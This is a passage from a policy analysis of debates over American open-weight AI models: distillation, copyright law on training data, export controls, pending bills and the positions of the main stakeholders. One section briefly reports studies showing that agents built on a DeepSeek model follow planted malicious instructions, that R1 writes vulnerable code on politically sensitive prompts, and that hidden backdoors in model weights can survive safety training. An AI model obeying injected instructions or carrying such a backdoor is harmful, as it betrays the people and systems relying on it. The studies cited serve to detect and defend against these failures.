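A bipartisan group in Congress also preferred defence to punishment. On 22 October CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) described a bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, would help companies counter foreign distillation. One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Such guidance would not directly burden American open developers, but it could hinder them if vendors became better at detecting everyone who trains on their outputs, including honest customers.

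In November, the government acted against Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Renting this computing power had let them use Nvidia processors without importing any. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

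Days later the department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm. It cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that they had done so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), exporting anything covered by the export regulations to these companies now requires a licence, which officials will refuse by default. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, according to the *New York Times*, as cited in The Business Times. The listing may well hurt Alibaba, a leading Chinese publisher of open models, though the department did not give distillation as a reason.

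If Moonshot's own estimate is right, the export controls on chips could set it back by six months or more per release, which is longer than most estimates of the time it gains by distilling. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg asked Washington to keep these controls.

### The administration's position on copyright

The White House has agreed with Zuckerberg on training data for more than a year. When Trump presented his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said that developers could not be expected to pay for every book and article a model learns from, and that China did not pay. The written plan proposed no change to copyright law.

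In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress on a national AI law, the administration said it believes that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law. But it acknowledged arguments to the contrary and recommended leaving the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate licences collectively without breaking antitrust law, as long as the legislation did not decide when a developer needs a licence. The Justice Department took the same view of training in its September filing in the OpenAI cases.

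This only partly answers Zuckerberg's appeal. The administration shares his view that training should be lawful, but it has advised Congress not to settle the matter. If Judge Stein, who is hearing those cases, or an appeals court then rules against the developers, they will have the president's agreement but no statute to rely on. Zuckerberg could reasonably ask for more, and his essay would have been clearer if he had.

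The White House has itself tried to reduce the burden of state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and asked for a federal standard that would override many of them. California's disclosure law is a possible target, though striking it down would save developers little work.

### The Copyright Office disagrees

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, has a much less favourable view of the developers' case. In May 2025 it released a pre-publication version of a report on AI training, in which it said it expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not. The Office considered the claim strong for research and analysis that don't put the works back on the market, but weak for commercial use of huge numbers of works to produce competing material, especially if the developer obtained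 the works illegally.

The Office also accepted that market dilution can count as harm under the fourth fair use factor, a month before Judge Chhabria made the same argument in *Kadrey*. The Justice Department rejects that theory, so a judge in New York could face conflicting views from two parts of the federal government, neither of which binds the court.

The day after the report came out, Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. She sued to keep her job, and that September an appeals court let her return while the case went on. Many of the report's supporters suspected that the report was why Trump dismissed her, but the timing is the main evidence for this.

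The Office did not recommend new legislation either. It thought that developers and copyright owners should have time to build a licensing market, and that the government should step in only if the market failed for a particular kind of work. It agrees with the White House on this point, although the two expect different things from the courts.

### Bills on training data

The best-known federal bills on training data would all tighten the rules:

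| Bill or draft | Sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (July 2025) | Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Let people sue over training on their personal data or copyrighted work without their consent |
| TRAIN Act (reintroduced July 2025) | Peter Welch | Let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records |
| CLEAR Act (February 2026) | Adam Schiff and John Curtis | Make developers notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works they used before releasing a model |
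| Discussion draft of a national AI law (March 2026) | Marsha Blackburn | Declare that unauthorised training on copyrighted works is not fair use |

None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. But their sponsors include Republicans who usually support Trump, so White House support does not guarantee that Congress will agree.

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is the most relevant to Meta. Five days before he introduced his bill, he chaired a Senate hearing on AI companies' use of pirated books, and Meta's downloads were a main subject. The bill would require developers to get a person's express consent before training on their work, so fair use would no longer protect the training in practice. A successful plaintiff could get at least $1,000, and more if their losses or the developer's profits were larger.

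The bill also covers works that aren't registered with the Copyright Office. If a million forum posters could each claim $1,000, a developer would owe $1 billion for text that now carries almost no risk. A small open developer could neither pay that nor ask a million people for permission.

American developers would then be limited to text that is openly licensed or out of copyright unless they obtained consent, which is nearly the restriction Kandpal and colleagues tested with Comma. That would be a serious handicap, and Zuckerberg's warning about training data is much stronger as an objection to Hawley's bill than as a description of the law in August 2026. The TRAIN and CLEAR Acts, by contrast, would expose developers to more lawsuits but leave the legality of training unchanged.

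Congress could help Zuckerberg most by adding an exception for AI training to the Copyright Act, like the ones in Japan and Singapore. No prominent bill does this, and the White House has not asked for one.

### Support for American open models

The administration has been more supportive of open models than of changing the law to help them. In its 2025 action plan, it called leading American open models strategically valuable because they might become global standards. In July 2026 officials were considering further steps, and Semafor reported that a senior White House official had not ruled out executive action on concerns about China and open models. Reflection AI, an American startup that makes open models, had been pitching the administration a new framework for them.

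Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave his clearest endorsement of American open-source AI at the Black Hat security conference the week before Zuckerberg's essay. He said the administration was looking for ways to make it "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He called it vital for startups that might otherwise lack access to advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. He also rejected conventional regulation, which he thought would be obsolete within 48 hours. He did not mention training data or distillation in the remarks Nextgov reported.

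The same day, the White House told major developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its new voluntary testing programme. Under an executive order from June, national security agencies design classified tests to find models that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and may examine a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. The exemption helps open developers commercially, because a 30-day review could use up half of the two-month lead that Zuckerberg values.

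The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. A better argument for exempting open models is that most are well behind the frontier and Chinese developers wouldn't take part anyway, so the programme would delay only American developers. That argument weakens as open models catch up, and officials reportedly plan to include the most capable ones. Zuckerberg can hardly object on principle, since he proposed in his essay that leading laboratories give the government their models before they are finished.

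Official enthusiasm has produced little so far. On 20 August, ten days after the essay, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI was absent from the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The omission may not mean much, because publishing weights is a way of releasing a model and not a separate technology. Stan also noted that the science office still had to deliver an AI plan.

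Congress has moved a little further, advancing a bill in early September to promote the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill fits Zuckerberg's goal of American leadership, and warning people about Chinese models is milder than the access restrictions he opposes.

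### Limits on the government's use of Chinese models

Other proposals restrict access, but only for the government and the companies that sell to it. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670. It would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Agencies also could not buy software built on those models. Zhou points out that an American company with a product based on a Chinese model might lose its federal customers.

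The Senate's version of the annual defence bill for 2027 applies only to the Defense Department but defines the models more broadly. Section 1651 would bar the department from buying or using models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu. It would also bar "derivative models", which Zhou describes as models substantially derived from a restricted one by methods such as fine-tuning, merging and distillation. In mid-October the House and Senate still had to agree on a final text.

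The definition includes derivatives because otherwise a vendor could briefly fine-tune Kimi, give it an American name and sell it to the Pentagon. But the definition could also cover models from American laboratories that have done nothing covert. It would probably cover a model that Cursor built on the weights of Kimi K2.5. Inkling is harder to classify. Thinking Machines used examples from Kimi only to start fine-tuning a model of its own, so officials would have to decide whether Inkling is "substantially" derived.

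An American developer that wanted defence customers would then have to avoid the Chinese open models that are among the best teacher models it can lawfully use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit it from distilling their models. Unlike the Huizenga bill, section 1651 would put Americans at a disadvantage for distillation that the model's owner allows.

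## Who supports the appeal, who opposes it, and who would benefit

Support for Zuckerberg's three requests varies widely. Much of the American technology industry has publicly defended open models, and even Anthropic opposes a ban on Chinese ones. Few prominent people have proposed a law that would let developers distil closed models against their owners' wishes. The main author and publisher groups are fighting in court against unpaid training on their works.

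### The July letter

The broadest statement of support, the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, predates Zuckerberg's essay. It asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the startup investor Y Combinator, published it on 24 July 2026. By 27 July it had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land. Microsoft's later copy lists more than 270, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, but Anthropic didn't sign.

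The signatories argue that startups and universities can build on an open model without training one from scratch, and that a company running its own copy doesn't depend on a single supplier. They also want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

The letter's signatories take a view of distillation close to Zuckerberg's, placing it in "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". But they also concede that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", and recommend targeted legal and commercial measures against such efforts. Zuckerberg made no such concession in his essay 17 days later. A company can sign the letter and still forbid its customers to train competing models on its outputs, as OpenAI, Google and Meta all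 do.

The letter doesn't mention copyright either. That may be why Comcast could sign it even though its film studio, Universal, has sued the Chinese company MiniMax for copyright infringement. The long list of signatories is good evidence that the industry wants Washington to leave open models alone, but very weak evidence that it wants new law on training data or distillation.

Many signatories would also profit from more open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run models on. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, signed too, so some of the most detailed public estimates of how much distillation helps come from a supporter of open models.

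### A law to free distillation

The most precise proposal came from Ben Thompson three weeks before the essay. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson (2026) argued that the leading laboratories would survive Chinese competition but that the United States needed open models of its own. He wants a law that would make explicit that collecting data to train models is fair use and would bar terms of service that forbid distillation, "for U.S. companies at a minimum" (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

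Thompson argues that American open developers have to obey the leading laboratories' terms, which makes their models worse than the Chinese ones. The Americans then learn from Chinese models that themselves learned from American ones. Thompson would rather let them "go to the source". The laboratories would give up their bans on distillation and in return would no longer have to fear lawsuits over their own training data. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) liked that the plan addressed the hypocrisy of laboratories that train on unlicensed data but forbid distillation of their own models.

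Thompson, unlike Zuckerberg, recognizes that a contract is what stops an honest American startup from distilling Claude. But authors, who have no part in the bargain, would lose their claims against the laboratories and get nothing in return except perhaps cheaper AI.

Thompson also leaves open whether the law should protect foreign distillers. If it covered only American companies, Anthropic could still enforce its terms against Moonshot. If it covered everyone, Chinese laboratories could legally buy Claude's answers and train on them, as long as they didn't lie to get an account. Thompson may not mind this much, since he considers distillation nearly impossible to stop. But if Anthropic's October safeguards work as well as it says, distillation may be easier to stop than he thought.

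His answer to the worry about investment is that open models are free to download but not to run. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's Sol, but it reportedly needed significantly more tokens for the same work. If it needed twice as many output tokens, customers would pay the same for output from either model. A laboratory with a more efficient model could therefore keep its customers even after an open competitor matched its quality. This is a fair point about very large models, but it applies less to small distilled ones, which developers design to be cheap to run.

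Investors have made similar arguments. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that other Western developers have no direct, lawful way to use American frontier models for training. It argues that learning from a stronger model reduces the cost of discovering how to make a model useful. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, called in September for an American distillation regime. Y Combinator funds startups that spend heavily on AI, so cheaper models would help them even if they never train one.

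### What authors and publishers would lose

No rights holders' group appears to have answered the essay directly, but several have since argued in court against the rule Zuckerberg seems to want. The Authors Guild is one of the plaintiffs asking Judge Stein to rule against OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), it calls the companies' use of books illegal and reports that both sides had filed their last briefs by late November.

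In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that a robust market in licences for AI training already exists, so developers harm it when they copy without paying. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI, for example, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence.

Matthew Sag, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argues that copyright owners have no right to control the market for transformative uses and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. He adds that a licence signed to get access to material, or to avoid a lawsuit, doesn't prove there is a broader market for training rights.

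If Congress declared training to be fair use, copyright owners whose work is easy to obtain would probably lose most. Developers would no longer pay to avoid lawsuits, but they would still pay for material they couldn't otherwise get. A newspaper could still sell access to its paywalled archive and new reporting, but a novelist would have much less to sell, because a developer could buy one copy of the book and scan it.

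The government's case for free training is partly about competition. Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the department's September filing said requiring paid licences would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage". The Copyright Alliance (2025) had already rejected the idea that licensing holds AI back, arguing that the real hindrance would be a system that discouraged people from creating new work and left future models to train on more and more synthetic text. The warning about new work is plausible over decades, but the one about synthetic text looks weaker, since distilled models have learned a great deal from it.

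Alan Shimel, who runs the technology news publisher Techstrong, makes a better objection in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (2026). He asks who should bear the cost if a national project needs work that private companies and people paid to create. A government that needs land for a road has to pay the owner. Zuckerberg could reply that if training is fair use, authors never had a right to be paid for it, so nobody has taken anything from them. That reply works if the courts agree with him. But if Congress changed the law because the courts had ruled for the authors, it would be taking away a right they had just won, and Zuckerberg's reply would no longer answer Shimel's objection.

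Authors are divided. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, explains why Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, opposes the theory of market dilution. Authors also build on earlier works, and the group warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A novelist whose book competed with the novels that influenced it might face the same claim.

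### The closed laboratories

On 27 July Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on open-weight models. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban them and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

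Amodei's argument about chips is a serious problem for Zuckerberg. Distilling a model takes much less computing power than training one from scratch, so Chinese laboratories can build better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. This partly defeats the export controls. If Zuckerberg wants to keep those controls and also let everyone distil, he is supporting both the controls and a way around them.

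Zuckerberg could avoid the problem by asking for this freedom only for Americans, or only for developers who don't use false accounts. Amodei's statement wouldn't rule out that narrower freedom, because it is about operations in authoritarian countries, but Anthropic's commercial terms still would.

Techdirt mocked the statement two days later with a headline claiming that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. That claim is exaggerated if distillation saves Chinese laboratories only a few months in some fields. But mandatory testing could burden open developers more than closed ones, because a closed developer can still fix a flaw discovered after release.

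OpenAI's position is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Five days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed the letter defending such models. The positions are compatible because the signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The letter's wording also lets OpenAI keep its ban on distillation.

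### What Meta would gain

Casey Newton sees the essay's proposals as a list of Meta's commercial interests. In *Superintelligence is a dragon*, published in his newsletter Platformer, he argues that looser data rules would help Meta fight its copyright lawsuits, and that legal protection for distillation would let it "draft off the innovations of the frontier labs". Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of those labs.

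Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to an Associated Press report that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. Fortune (2026) thought Meta's return to open models might be an attempt to regain momentum and reassure investors. Meta also has experience using other companies' models as teachers. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company was using open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to help train its next model.

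Meta also has a business reason to favour open models. Almost all of its revenue comes from advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models. If competition from open models pushes prices down, those two lose income, while Meta can put cheap AI into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and keep selling advertisements. Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one increases demand for the other, as with petrol and cars. A company usually wants its complements to be cheap, and Meta can help make AI cheaper by giving some models away.

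This motive is weaker than it was in the Llama years, because Meta now sells access to its own closed models. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg also plans to auction computing power to people who want more of it. The more Meta earns from such sales, the less it gains from low prices and from competitors who can distil its models.

Other groups have interests in the three requests too:

| Group | Looser rules on training data | Freedom to distil closed models | Access to foreign open models |
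|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Lower legal risk | Some help in catching up | Useful teachers, but also competitors |
| American startups and universities | Lower legal risk | The largest gain | Strong teachers at little cost |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Lower legal risk | A smaller lead | More pressure on prices |
| Authors and publishers | Less licensing income | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
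| Businesses that use AI | Perhaps slightly better models | Cheaper models | Cheaper models and a second supplier |

Meta's commercial conflict with the closed laboratories is therefore over distillation and the price of models, not over training data.

Meta might also get what it wants on training data without a new law. When the publishers sued Meta in May, the company replied, according to Fortune, that courts had "rightly found" that training on copyrighted material can be fair use. If the courts agree with Meta in the pending cases, most of the legal burden Zuckerberg seems to be complaining about will disappear.

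### Why the motive doesn't settle the question

Newton's list of the interests behind Zuckerberg's appeal is accurate, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg is wrong, because someone can benefit from a policy and still be right about its effects. Likewise, his fiancé's job doesn't make Newton's objection wrong.

Zuckerberg's motive matters more for claims that readers have to take on trust. He never specifies the restrictions on training data he complains about, so readers have reason to want evidence from someone with less at stake. His argument that a ban on foreign models would leave Americans with worse AI requires less trust, because anyone can compare the models.

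Mike Masnick and the campaign group Fight for the Future both distrust Meta but accept much of Zuckerberg's argument. Writing in Techdirt, Masnick also agrees with what Zuckerberg says about distillation. But he thinks Zuckerberg became concerned about concentrated power only when Meta began losing the AI race, and that Meta usually supports openness to improve its own market position.

Fight for the Future (2026) responded the day the essay appeared. Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, said people need open models to understand and counter attacks on voting and benefits systems, and to recognise when AI is manipulating them. The group has campaigned against Meta's business for years, so its agreement counts for more than a chip company's. Its statement covers open models and decentralisation but doesn't mention training data or distillation.

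Lane suspects Meta of planning "the Google Android play". Google gives away Android's basic code, but phone makers that want its app store have to accept its conditions. Meta could similarly win users with free models and then tie those users to services it controls. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, which sets a revenue threshold and requires branding, makes this more believable.

The suspicion is a reason to write any new law carefully. A right to distil that covered every company's models would let startups distil Meta's as well as Anthropic's. An exception for training data could apply only to developers that publish their weights, so Meta would lose it if it closed its models again. Zuckerberg proposes neither condition. A subsidy for American open models in general would need more caution, since Meta could collect the money and then stop releasing open models.

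### Whether to keep foreign models out

The request to leave foreign open models alone has the widest support. A week before the essay, Fedasiuk described two camps in Washington. One wanted to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure because of security risks and stolen intellectual property. The other, largely software engineers and technologists, warned about the cost of such restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones.

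Some evidence supports the security case. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Two months later the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. A developer could also hide a backdoor in a model's weights, and Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that ordinary safety training can fail to remove one.

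A hospital or power company has good reason to worry about this even if it runs the model on its own computers and sends no data to China. But a Chinese model could do far more damage writing control software for a power station than summarising public documents, where the risk is small. CrowdStrike was one of the first 25 signatories of the July letter, so it evidently didn't think its findings justified restricting open models in general.

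Dependence on China is another concern. Chinese laboratories could stop publishing their best models or tighten their licences. American companies that had built products on those models would then have to look elsewhere for newer ones, though they could keep using the versions they had already downloaded. Thompson shares this concern but wants better American models rather than a ban.

Amodei's statement for Anthropic, which would profit from a ban, contains perhaps the best argument against one. He most fears that an authoritarian government will use AI for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, regardless of what American businesses download. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse open models. A ban on use by American businesses wouldn't stop them, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

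Zuckerberg's own interest is less clear here than in the other two requests. He opposes a ban on Chinese models, even though it would leave Meta with one of the strongest open models Americans could lawfully use. He may do so because Meta learns from Chinese models or fears that restrictions on them would spread to Meta's own models. Even so, opposing a measure that would remove competitors makes him somewhat more credible on this point.

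The evidence supports restricting Chinese models in weapons, critical infrastructure and sensitive government systems, where a hidden flaw could be disastrous. It doesn't support a general ban. Zuckerberg objects to restricting "people and companies" but doesn't say whether he would accept these narrower limits.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The safety objection applies to American and Chinese open models alike. If looser rules produce stronger open models, some could one day help a terrorist make a virus or break into a power grid. Nobody could then recall the weights, and people who had downloaded them could remove the developer's safeguards.

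*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It replies that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also argues that outsiders can find flaws in open models by examining them, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

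This is a good reply for cybersecurity. In July, for example, a Chinese open model was used to defend Hugging Face. A defender who finds a flaw in a program can fix it, and millions of computers can install the fix within days. But many organisations install fixes late or never, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

The reply is much weaker for biology, which the letter doesn't mention. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years at best. Giving everyone the same model wouldn't remove that difference in speed. He doesn't claim to know that open models would increase this risk, and he wants developers to test for it before release. He also mentions research on new training methods that might make open models safer.

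Zuckerberg gives biology more attention than the signatories do. He would control the physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments, and he points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He also says that society should change its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That may work for a closed model, but people would already have an open model's weights by the time the first example emerged. Newton similarly objects in Platformer that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of".

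The more the appeal improves open models, the more it would add to this danger. If freedom to distil saves American developers a few months in some fields, dangerous abilities would probably arrive a few months sooner at most. Supporters can't expect it to transform American open models without also increasing the harm those models could do in the wrong hands.

Zuckerberg's offer to share unfinished models with the government could reduce the risk if officials tested them for biological and cyber capabilities before Meta published the weights. But he describes this early access mainly as a way for the government to protect critical systems, and he doesn't propose letting it stop a release.
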